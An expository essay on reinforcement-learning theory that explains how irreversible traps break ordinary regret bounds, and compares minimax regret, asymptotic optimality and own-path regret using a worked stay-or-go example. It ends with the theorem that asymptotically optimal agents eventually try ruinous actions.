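# Regret and optimality criteria for environments containing irreversible traps

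## What an irreversible trap does to the ordinary measure of regret

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Because it starts without knowing how its environment works, it sometimes takes actions that a better informed agent would avoid. Theorists measure the lost reward as regret, which is the reward that the best policy for the environment would have collected minus the reward that the learner collected. They usually aim for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

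Low regret is a reasonable aim only if the effects of mistakes wear off. Somebody who spends an afternoon at the worse of two slot machines can still play the better one for the rest of the year. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, and calls such irreparable errors catastrophes. The standard formal model of a catastrophe is a trap, a state or region that the agent cannot leave and from which the best long-run reward it can still get is lower than it was before. If a world may contain a trap, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without some further assumption. Theorists have proposed other criteria in response, and these differ so much that an agent in permanent ruin fully satisfies some of them.

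### Worlds, policies and values

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the interaction between agent and environment in its most general form. At each step n = 0, 1, 2, … the agent takes an action aₙ and receives an observation oₙ and a reward rₙ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything so far. A policy π maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions if the agent randomises. An environment μ maps a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation and reward. The environment need not be simple or allow recovery from mistakes. Many theorems need more structure and are usually stated for a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the world has states and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 loses little generality because, as Leike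 points out, rescaling bounded rewards doesn't change the optimal policies.

An endless sum of rewards can diverge, so theorists discount. They pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each later reward by one more power of it. The value of a policy is then

V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the expectation over whatever randomness the policy and the environment contain. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the factor in front cancels this, so that a reward of 1 for ever has a value of exactly 1. The discount factor also fixes how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, which makes the agent roughly comparable to one with a lifetime of 100 steps. Leike defines an effective horizon, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1/2 it comes to 69 steps: half of everything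 that counts for such an agent happens in the first 69.

Write V\*(μ) for the highest value that any policy achieves in μ. Regret from the start is

Reg(π, μ) = V\*(μ) − V(π, μ)

The comparator, the policy on the left of the subtraction, knows μ and starts in the same initial state as the learner. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses this form. Leike drops the discounting and subtracts the learner's expected total reward over m steps from the best possible expected total, which gives a regret R_m between 0 and m. Regret is sublinear if R_m/m goes to zero as m grows. In the discounted form, 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the horizon, so sublinear regret means that Reg goes to zero as γ approaches 1, and linear regret means that Reg stays above some fixed positive number. Subconstant regret is a much stricter target that requires the total loss, not just the loss per step, to go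 to zero. Plaut and colleagues aim for it in a model where the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe.

Kosoy's notation also makes the idea of a trap precise. Let V⁰(s) be the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the best value available from state s, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the same limit for an agent that takes action a in s and behaves optimally from then on. An action is safe if it attains the highest Q⁰ in its state. If Q⁰(s, a) is lower than V⁰(s), the action loses value that the agent cannot recover, however well it acts afterwards. Taking the limit separates permanent losses from temporary setbacks. A setback that loses 50 steps of reward lowers the normalised value by 50(1 − γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1, whereas a permanent loss does not vanish.

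For MDPs in which the agent can always get back to where it was, Leike cites a regret bound of order dS√(At), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and t steps. Here d is the diameter, the number of steps a policy needs on average to travel from one state to any other. As long as d is finite, average regret per step goes to zero, because √t grows more slowly than t. But no policy can leave a trap, so a trap makes the diameter infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

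### Two worlds that look alike until it is too late

An empty bound might only mean that somebody should look for a better algorithm. Kosoy has a two-world example that closes off this hope.

In the first world, the agent starts in state s₁ and receives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂, stays there, and receives 0 forever. The second world is the same, but with a and b swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in.

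Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is a. The agent has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both worlds. It falls into the trap at once, losing the reward of all T steps, with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. The two regrets therefore add up to at least T, and the larger is at least T/2. This holds for every algorithm, however much computation it has and even if it knows that the world is one of these two, because the loss comes before any evidence.

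The example predates Kosoy's version. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes a pair of worlds in which the first output decides between "heaven", with full reward ever after, and "hell", with none. Leike repeats the example and calculates that an agent that commits to one action has a regret of m in one world and 0 in the other. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They argue that an agent can neither ignore an untried action, because it could lead to paradise, nor risk it, because it could lead to disaster. In a later research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut objects that most algorithms with formal guarantees amount to trying every possible behaviour, which would be unacceptable in a robotic surgeon.

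The argument also holds in settings less contrived than these toy examples, where the very first move is fatal. Chen (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State*, studies a decision-maker who spends a fixed budget on a stream of requests while each choice also shifts the state of the system, as when a provider of large models sends jobs to computing clusters that slow down under load. The decision-maker knows the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, and lacks only the frequencies of the different requests. Chen constructs two sets of frequencies, each of which makes a different region of the state space the right one to settle in. The system must enter one region permanently before enough requests have arrived to tell the two sets apart. Over T rounds, every policy then loses at least (1 − ε)(T − 1)/8 in one of the two cases, where ε is any constant between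 0 and 1 fixed in advance. If the decision-maker is told which region is right and given a low-cost way into it, Chen's algorithm reduces the loss to order √T under the same regularity conditions, which makes the problem learnable.

Theorists who want a guarantee must therefore add an assumption. Kosoy lets the agent delegate some decisions to an advisor and proves a regret bound for this setting. Plaut and colleagues group the usual assumptions into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and external help. Another response is to leave the problem unchanged and ask for the best that an unaided agent can do.

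### Stay or go

In Kosoy's pair of worlds, the agent must immediately choose between two actions, both of which are gambles. The example therefore cannot show which criteria would reward an agent for declining to gamble.

Suppose an agent has two actions, "stay" and "go". Staying gives a reward of 1/2 on that step and changes nothing. Going is irreversible. From that step on, the agent receives 1 per step forever in the good world, G, or 0 per step forever in the bad world, B. Staying looks the same in both worlds, so the agent can't learn which one it is in by staying.

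In world B, going is a trap in Kosoy's sense because it lowers the long-run value available to the agent from 1/2 to 0. World G has no trap. There, the agent loses 1/2 for each step it delays going, but it can go at any time, and the long-run value available to it remains 1.

All that a policy decides is when to go. Call that step τ. It may be random, and it is infinite if the agent never goes. Since the agent learns nothing while it stays, τ has the same distribution in both worlds. The steps before τ carry a share 1 − γ^τ of the total discounted weight, and the steps from τ onwards carry the remaining γ^τ. If x is the expected value of γ^τ, then

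Value in G = (1 − x)/2 + x = (1 + x)/2

Value in B = (1 − x)/2

The best policy for G goes at once and has a value of 1. The best policy for B never goes and has a value of 1/2. Subtraction gives

Regret in G = (1 − x)/2

Regret in B = x/2

One can read x as the share of its discounted future that the agent stakes on going. The two regrets add up to 1/2 for any value of x.

The agent now has to weigh one world against the other, and the traditional cautious approach is to consider the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a policy's maximum regret as its highest regret over a class of possible models, and calls a policy minimax optimal if it minimises this maximum. The approach works well in worlds that reset after every episode, where the survey gives a minimax regret that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In this example, the larger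 of (1 − x)/2 and x/2 is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/2, so the minimax regret is 1/4. This value doesn't depend on the discount factor, so looking further ahead doesn't reduce it. The regret is therefore linear again, even though the agent had a perfectly safe option all along.

Several quite different policies come out at or near 1/4. For γ = 0.99:

| Policy | x | Regret in G | Regret in B | Chance of ending in the trap in B |
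|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never go | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay for 69 steps, then go | 0.4998 | 0.2501 | 0.2499 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin once: go at once or never | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| On every step, go with probability 1/101 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The agent that waits 69 steps learns nothing while it waits. The delay is only a hedge that uses up half of the discounted weight, so whatever happens next can affect only the other half. With γ = 0.999, the corresponding wait would be 693 steps. In world B this agent is certain to end in the trap, yet its worst-case regret is practically as low as any agent's can be.

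Every policy that minimises worst-case regret in this example has at least a 1/2 probability of disaster in B. The quantity γ^τ is at most 1 if the agent ever goes and 0 if it never does, so x cannot exceed the probability of ever going, and the minimising policies all have x = 1/2. The coin toss is the safest of them, with a risk of exactly 1/2. The policy that is certain to avoid the trap has a worst-case regret of 1/2, which is twice the minimum and the same as that of the policy that goes on the first step.

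This is because regret treats two different kinds of loss the same way. An agent that stays too long in G could stop its losses at any moment if it knew it was in G, but an agent that has gone in B can't stop them even with full knowledge. Regret counts only the size of the loss, which is 1/2 per step in both cases.

The formula is right to count a permanent heaven that the agent never enters as a loss, because a criterion that ignored it would recommend that the agent never try anything. If hell is worse than missing heaven, then arguably the rewards are at fault rather than the formula, and hell should have a large negative reward instead of 0. That is partly right, but in this example a larger penalty mostly causes delay.

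### Where the criteria part ways

A criterion can require, permit or penalise entering a trap. It requires entry if every policy that meets the criterion enters the trap. It permits entry if entering does not worsen the agent's score. It penalises entry if entering causes a loss that later learning cannot recover.

Regret measured from the start penalises an agent for entering the trap. An agent in B that goes at step τ loses γ^τ/2, and nothing it does afterwards reduces that loss. Several of the alternatives lack this merit. However, an agent that minimises its worst-case regret will still accept the penalty when its regret in the other world could otherwise be as large. If the criterion instead requires sublinear regret in both worlds, no policy satisfies it, so it gives no guidance.

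To get a different result, a theorist has to change one of three things: how heavily the criterion penalizes a catastrophe, what it averages over, or where the comparator starts.

Suppose that world B gives a reward of −10 per step after the agent goes, instead of 0, setting aside the convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret in B becomes 10.5x, the two regrets balance at x = 1/22, and at γ = 0.99 the best fixed waiting time rises from 69 steps to 308. After that wait the agent still goes, and in B it is still certain to enter the trap. An agent willing to toss a weighted coin at the start can reduce its risk to 1 in 22. A larger penalty lowers that risk further, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) goes further and allows rewards with no lower limit, so that a single action can be arbitrarily harmful; it notes that most earlier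 work on sequential decisions assumes recoverable errors. Another possibility is to remove catastrophe from the reward and track it separately.

Taking the maximum over worlds has the advantage of requiring no judgment about which world is likelier. But it is odd that an agent with excellent reason to think it lives in B gets the same recommendation as one with excellent reason to think it lives in G. Averaging over a prior, a probability distribution over worlds, takes those reasons into account but makes the verdict depend on the prior.

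Of the choices made in defining regret, where the comparator starts is probably the most damaging. In the regret defined above, the comparator starts where the learner began and then follows its own sequence of states. Plaut and colleagues likewise keep separate sequences of states for the agent and for the supervisor they compare it with. Kosoy notes that some definitions of regret for learning in episodes instead start the comparator wherever the learner has ended up. They use as their benchmark how well the best policy would have done in the current episode after everything the learner did in earlier ones, so a trap from an earlier episode counts as "given".

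Hutter made the same change in 2000, later in the paper that presents heaven and hell. After showing that no single policy does well in both worlds, he proposed counting the decisions in the agent's actual history that differ from what the informed policy would have chosen. A wrong first choice then counts as one error rather than the loss of a lifetime's reward. "In a sense, this is fairer," he wrote, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. By this count, an agent in hell makes one mistake and none afterwards, so its error rate approaches zero even though its reward stays at zero.

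## Judging a learner from wherever it has ended up: asymptotic optimality and own-path regret

Hutter's way of counting has a good case behind it. In Kosoy's pair of worlds, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one world, so requiring sublinear regret from the start can't distinguish between algorithms or give a designer an achievable goal. We can still compare how well each algorithm does with the opportunities it has left. Similarly, a hospital that calls in a second surgeon after a botched operation judges her by how the patient fares from then on, compared with how well that patient could still have fared. The analogy is imperfect because the learner also made the original mistake, though it did so before it had any evidence.

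Asymptotic optimality and own-path regret both start the comparator from wherever the learner has ended up. They require no prior over worlds and no assumption that mistakes wear off, and some agents satisfy them in a very wide range of worlds.

### Optimal in the end, or optimal on average

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave the idea its usual form. Let hₜ be the history up to step t, V(π, μ | hₜ) the value of carrying on with policy π from there, and V\*(μ | hₜ) the best value that any policy can still get from there. Both values ignore the past and rescale the remaining discount weights so that they again add up to 1. (Without the rescaling every value would shrink to zero and every policy would pass.) A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

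V\*(μ | hₙ) − V(π, μ | hₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the same gap vanishes on average:

(1/n) · Σₜ₌₁ⁿ [V\*(μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ)] → 0 as n → ∞

In both lines hₜ is the history that π itself produced. When chance plays a part, the convergence has to happen with probability 1.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so the best value is always 2/3. Strong optimality requires the agent's probability of choosing the better arm to approach 1, while weak optimality only requires the proportion of steps on which it chooses that arm to approach 1.

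Suppose an agent pulls the worse arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a schedule that Leike uses for a similar purpose. By step 1,024 it has done so 11 times, about 1% of the time, and the percentage keeps falling, so the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because on each of those steps its value falls short by at least (1 − γ)/3, which is 0.0033 at γ = 0.99, however old the agent gets. Now suppose an agent pulls the worse arm on step t with probability 1/t. It also keeps doing so forever, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But its value is an expectation taken before the draw, so the gap at step t is at most 1/(3t), and the agent is strongly optimal.

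### What the 2011 theorems rule out

Lattimore and Hutter considered all deterministic computable environments, meaning every world that a program could simulate without random numbers. Their policies are also deterministic, so each history leads to one action. They proved that in this setting no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, whatever computable discount function the agent uses.

The proof starts from a world in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long unbroken runs of "down", since each one would pull its value below 1/2 by a fixed amount. So after some step it never again plays "down" for long enough to cover a quarter of its discounted weight, which takes 29 steps at γ = 0.99. The proof then changes the world from that step on, so that a run of "downs" gives a reward of 1 from the 29th onwards.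 The policy never plays a long enough run to discover this, so its value stays at or below 1/2, when playing "down" throughout would be worth at least 3/4. A policy must keep exploring to avoid missing such rewards, but deliberate exploration keeps lowering its value.

Weak optimality allows the detours if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Whether they can depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because to learn whether an unfamiliar course of action is worthwhile, it must follow that course for about an effective horizon. With geometric discounting, the powers of γ used so far, the horizon is the same at every time step, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability 1. The policy keeps a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. On step t it also starts, with probability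 1/t, a burst of random actions lasting log t steps. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but they become rare enough that their effect on the average vanishes.

The construction fails if step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from step t onwards then add up to 1/t, and half of that falls on the next t steps, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Exploring for a whole horizon therefore takes as many steps as the agent has already taken, and the agent has to do this repeatedly. No weakly optimal policy exists for this discount function.

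Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable policy is weakly optimal under any discount function, because for any such policy one can build an environment that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent departs from it. They don't seem much troubled by this, since such an environment has to be about as complex as the policy itself and few real environments are adversarial.

### Agents that pass

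AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, fails even the weak test because it stops exploring too soon in some worlds. Later agents explore more and can also handle worlds with randomness.

| Agent | Guarantee | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's policy | weak, in deterministic worlds | geometric |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | none |
| BayesExp | weak | horizon grows more slowly than t |
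| Inq | strong | horizon stays bounded |

Thompson sampling keeps a probability for each candidate world. It draws one world at random according to these probabilities, acts optimally for that world over an effective horizon, and then draws again. The true world never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning more about what the best policy does. If the agent draws a world that predicts higher rewards than it receives, that world becomes less probable. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gave the first proof of convergence at this level of generality. It showed that the expected gap goes to zero, a property called optimality in mean. Cohen and colleagues list the agent as weakly optimal, but Leike leaves that question open and notes that neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other.

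Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp explores for a whole horizon when the expected information gain over that horizon exceeds a threshold, and otherwise collects reward. The threshold falls over time, but an agent with a suitable prior has only a finite amount to learn, so periods of exploration become rare.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) achieves strong asymptotic optimality with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m. At each step, it follows a given m-step expedition with probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). As the remaining information runs out, the probability of exploring goes to zero, and the agent's value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including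 stochastic ones.

This is consistent with the theorem of 2011, even though Inq handles deterministic worlds too, because the theorem covers only deterministic policies, a restriction that Leike emphasises. Its proof needs a last step after which the policy never again plays a long run of "down". Inq has no such step, because a long run always keeps some probability. As that probability shrinks, so does the expected value lost to such runs. Cohen and colleagues name this as the key advantage of a stochastic policy, which can let its chance of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often. The two slot-machine players above differ in the same way.

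Randomness alone isn't enough, though. Thompson sampling is random, but it commits to each world it draws for a whole horizon. Leike gives an example in which it keeps setting out on a two-step detour, and after the first step it always takes the second, even though turning back would be better. Its value at that point is too low by at least (γ − γ²)/2, about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and it keeps returning to that point forever. Inq avoids this by deciding afresh on every step whether to continue, but as a result it hardly ever completes an expedition. Its probability of following a ten-step expedition is capped at 1/1,100 on each step, so it would finish one this way less than once in 10³⁰ attempts.

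### Leike's verdict and his warning

Leike reviewed the notions of optimality proposed for general environments and found problems with nearly all of them. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Bayes optimality depends heavily on the prior. Sublinear regret is impossible. Asymptotic optimality avoids these problems, since some agents achieve it, others don't, and its definition doesn't depend on a prior. Leike concluded that it is the only nontrivial and objective notion of optimality for the general problem.

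He also advises treating the definition with caution. It gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because inside a trap all actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. The exploration it requires also tends to leave an agent destroyed or incapacitated, as the next section explains. Lattimore and Hutter had already noted that an agent would count as optimal after steering itself into an inescapable "hell", and they thought this unavoidable when learning in environments where some actions cannot be undone. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally" in their 2020 paper.

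Leike also objects that nothing the agent does in any finite period affects whether it counts as asymptotically optimal. This fits poorly with discounting, which is meant to make the near future matter more. The 2011 policy shows how lax the criterion is. At γ = 0.99, its bursts of log t steps are shorter than the 69-step horizon until t reaches about 6 × 10²⁰, even with base-2 logarithms.

### When the old promise comes back

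Asymptotic optimality does imply something about ordinary regret in recoverable worlds, which Leike defines as those where the past eventually stops mattering. If an agent in such a world follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the optimal one, the difference between the value it can expect from there and the value it could have expected had it behaved optimally all along goes to zero as t grows.

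He proves that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret from the start in any recoverable world, provided that the discount weights are positive, never increase, and give a horizon that grows more slowly than t. Optimality in mean brings the learner's value close to the best value available from where it is, and recoverability brings that best value close to the one available on the optimal path. The learner's value therefore approaches the value on the optimal path, and the rest of the proof turns this result about discounted values into one about total reward. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, and so is Inq, because it is strongly asymptotically optimal, which implies optimality in mean.

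In the stay-or-go example, world G is recoverable and world B, with its trap, is not.

Recoverability is a stricter condition than its name suggests, again because of the discount function. Suppose that an agent can always walk back from a worthless region to one that pays 1 per step, and that the walk takes 50 steps. The worthless region is not a trap in the ordinary sense. But at γ = 0.99 the best value from its far end is 0.605 instead of 1, no matter how much time has passed, so the world isn't recoverable under geometric discounting. It is recoverable if the agent's horizon grows, because a 50-step delay then matters less and less. The theorem therefore gives sublinear regret in this world for Thompson sampling with a slowly growing horizon, but not for Inq, whose guarantee requires a bounded horizon.

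### The same starting point in finite time

Theorists who want guarantees with actual numbers in them usually restrict themselves to MDPs with finitely many states. Several of their measures also start the comparator at the learner's current state. Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, study a learner that starts once and is never reset. With normalised values, their measure over T steps is

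Σₜ₌₀ᵀ⁻¹ [V\*(sₜ) − rₜ]

where sₜ is the state that the learner has actually reached and rₜ the reward it receives there. It differs from the summed gap between the best value and the learner's own value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so both are forms of own-path regret. Liu and Su had nothing to do with traps in mind. They wanted a benchmark for learners with little time. If a richer region lies N costly steps away and the learner has fewer than N steps to live, it should stay put, and a suitable γ makes the comparator equally short-sighted.

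For S states and A actions, Liu and Su's algorithm keeps this regret to order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, found matching upper and lower bounds. Their bound is also written as √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, but they do not normalise the values. In Liu and Su's units it becomes √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^0.5, which is an improvement.

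A finite-time guarantee can still take a long time to apply. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (Ji and Li, 2023) states that the theory of He and colleagues guarantees the optimal rate only once the number of steps T reaches S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴. For S = 100 states, A = 2 actions and γ = 0.99, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

Neither formula contains the diameter, which is infinite in an MDP with a trap. √T own-path regret is achievable in every finite MDP, including those with traps. Learners are no better at escaping traps than before, so the improvement must come entirely from the change of comparator.

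An older type of guarantee has the same feature. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") if, with high probability, its value is within ε of the best on all but a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, the horizon and the required accuracy. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, states the condition at the current state sₜ and considers it an advantage that the condition needs no assumptions about which states an agent can return to. Because the comparison is made at the current state, falling into a trap may use up only a few of the permitted bad steps.

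Kawaguchi's own proposal relaxes PAC-MDP, because he finds that PAC-MDP algorithms explore for too long to be practical. He compares the agent with an "h-reachable" optimum. Here "reachable" refers to the estimates of the transition probabilities that the agent could arrive at with h more samples of each action in each state, not to whether the agent can return to a state it has left.

In an appendix, he compares two ways of scoring total reward. He explains that regret from the start needs some assumption about reachable states. Average loss instead takes the shortfall from each state the learner visits and averages these over T steps. He writes that this "mitigates the effects of irreversible mistakes", though it changes only the score and not the rewards the agent receives.

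### Stay or go, from where the agent stands

The stay-or-go example makes the consequences easy to calculate. In world B the best value is 1/2 until the agent goes and 0 afterwards. On the step when it goes it receives 0 where 1/2 was available, and from then on it receives 0 where 0 is available. Its own-path regret is 1/2 in total, however long it lives. In world G the best value is always 1, and every step of staying adds another 1/2. With Liu and Su's measure, the policies from the earlier table come out as follows for large T:

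| Policy | Expected own-path regret in G | Expected own-path regret in B |
|---|---|---|
| Never go | T/2 | 0 |
| Go at once | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stay for 69 steps, then go | 34.5 | 1/2 |
| Toss a fair coin once: go at once or never | T/4 | 1/4 |
| On every step, go with probability 1/101 | 50 | 1/2 |

Regret measured from the start treated "never go" and "go at once" as equally bad in the worst case, at 1/2 each. Own-path regret is 1/2 for going at once in B and T/2 for never going in G. Kawaguchi's average loss, which leaves values unnormalised, is just as lopsided. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10,000, going at once in B scores 0.005 and never going in G scores about 49.5. Both measures therefore penalise the permanent mistake far less than the one the agent could correct at any moment.

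Unlike regret from the start, own-path regret can therefore be sublinear in both worlds, but only for an agent that is certain to go. If it has probability q > 0 of never going, its regret in G is at least qT/2, which is linear. The agent learns nothing by staying, so it goes with the same probability in B as in G. Every policy that meets the criterion therefore ends in the trap in B with probability 1. The same holds for strong and weak asymptotic optimality, so all three criteria demand disaster in the previous section's sense.

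Making the disaster worse adds little to own-path regret. If B gives a reward of −10 per step after the agent goes, going adds 10.5 to the agent's regret once. From the next step on, −10 per step is the best the agent can get, so its regret stops growing.

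## Why an asymptotically optimal agent ends up in a trap

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, unless the world already gives it nearly perfect rewards. The stay-or-go example has only two worlds, and in one of them going leads to a permanent reward of 1, but giving the agent more evidence and more options would not in general prevent the bad result.

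One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never be sure and might always be missing something huge. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test possibilities like this, even unlikely ones.

### Events and opportunities

The theorem's definitions are abstract because it covers every kind of event, not just disasters. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the agent standing at a certain bridge. It occurs at step t if the history hₜ belongs to it, and it is decidable if a program can determine whether any given finite history belongs to it. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent ever falls off the bridge.

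An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to bring it about. Formally, there must be a computable deterministic policy πᴱ, a decidable context τ, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that

- τ occurs infinitely often, and
- whenever τ occurs, following πᴱ for the next k steps would make the event E happen with probability greater than ε.

If no such combination exists, E "becomes inaccessible", though it may still be possible. Suppose that the bridge is the only danger and that it collapses on the n-th crossing with probability 1/n² for n ≥ 2. An agent that keeps crossing will eventually fall with probability 1/2. If it never falls, the event counts as inaccessible, because the risk eventually drops below any fixed ε.

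The theorem also needs an assumption about the true environment μ, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. In words, the agent never gets into a position where its value approaches the maximum of 1. In symbols,

lim sup V(π, μ | hₜ) < 1 as t → ∞, with probability 1

where the lim sup is the highest level to which the value keeps returning. The assumption is milder than it looks. A world may pay the maximum reward infinitely often and still satisfy it. At γ = 0.99, a world that pays 1 on every step except each hundredth, when it pays 0, never offers a value above 0.9942. The assumption fails if the bad steps become rarer and rarer, for instance if they fall only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the value then climbs closer to 1 in each gap.

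### What the theorems state

For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world that satisfies No Heaven, every event E either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result, that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. "Regularly" means that the context τ takes up a share of the agent's steps that doesn't shrink to zero. An opportunity that comes up once every 1,000 steps is regular, but one that comes up only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on isn't. With geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent can pass up all the rarer opportunities, because the steps on which it could benefit from them don't affect the long-run average.

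The theorems get the name "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated)" the cat from the case where E is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately don't say which histories count as destruction. Readers who want a definition may take it to mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes and receives. Cohen and colleagues worry that any such definition would be too narrow or too broad. For example, an agent might have arranged for a copy to run on another machine before the original stopped receiving rewards. Their proof only requires that a suitable set of histories exists. For readers who doubt that one does, they propose a person at a terminal who reads the history and answers whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. A human brain is, in principle, a probability distribution over answers, so the histories to which it would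 answer "yes" with probability above 0.9 form a well-defined set.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step in the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". By this lemma, for any behaviour b that a program could carry out, any decidable context C that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out b for m steps in a row from C infinitely many times.

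Suppose that C is standing at the bridge and b is walking across, which takes five steps. In the true world there is nothing on the other side, and the agent has already crossed three times without finding anything. A second world is identical to the true one until the agent completes its fourth crossing, and from then on gives a reward of 1 on every step, whatever the agent does. This second world is computable, because a program only has to simulate the true world and count crossings. The agent must therefore be optimal there too. Its first three crossings are no evidence against the second world, because they would have turned out the same way in both.

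In general, let ν(n) be the world that copies μ until the agent has completed b from C for the nth time, and gives reward 1 at every step after that. The agent is on the brink if it has completed b from C exactly n − 1 times and is one step short of completing it again.

1. On the brink, the best value available in ν(n) is 1, because one more step of b leads to heaven.
2. Suppose that the agent is on the brink infinitely often. Then it never takes that last step. If it did, it would have n completions, and this brink could never recur.
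3. So it never sees any difference between ν(n) and μ, and it does equally well in both.
4. By No Heaven, its value in μ eventually stays below 1 by some margin. In ν(n) it therefore falls short of the best value by at least that margin, infinitely often.
5. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality in ν(n). With probability 1, then, the agent is on any given brink only finitely often.

The lemma follows by induction on the length of b. If b lasts one step and the agent performs it from C exactly n times, then every later occurrence of C is a brink for ν(n + 1). This gives infinitely many brinks, which step 5 rules out. For b of m steps, the induction hypothesis is that the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often. If it completed all m steps exactly n times, every later run of the first m − 1 steps would end on a brink for ν(n + 1), which step 5 also rules out. The agent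 therefore completes b infinitely often.

Like the 2011 proof by Lattimore and Hutter, the construction puts the reward where the agent has stopped exploring. This time the agent cannot avoid the problem by randomising, because the lemma also covers random policies.

The lemma requires more than occasional random actions, because it holds for every recurring context, however rare. Consider an agent that explores on step t with probability 1/t. It explores infinitely often, but the chance that it never explores on any of steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is about 29%. If something valuable is available only at those steps, the agent may never discover it. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that simple exploration schedules can miss events that become visible at ever longer intervals.

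The argument is nearly identical for weakly optimal agents. If a brink took up a lasting share of the agent's time, the average gap would not go to zero, so the lemma holds for contexts that occur regularly.

### From trying to dying

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, then by definition some policy πᴱ brings it about with probability greater than ε within k steps of some recurring context. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy for k steps infinitely many times. Pick attempts that don't overlap. Each one multiplies the probability of survival by at most 1 − ε, so after N attempts

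P(E has not happened) ≤ (1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε = 0.01, an agent has at most a 50% chance of surviving 69 attempts and at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. With ε = 0.001, the bound falls to 1% after about 4,600 attempts. For any fixed ε, the bound goes to zero as N grows, which completes the proof.

Getting better at crossing bridges does not lower ε, because ε is defined by the most destructive policy available, not by the agent's usual behavior. An agent that has learned to cross safely can still walk off the side, and the lemma covers that action too. Skill offers no protection because the agent takes the ruinous action deliberately, to check whether it has become rewarding.

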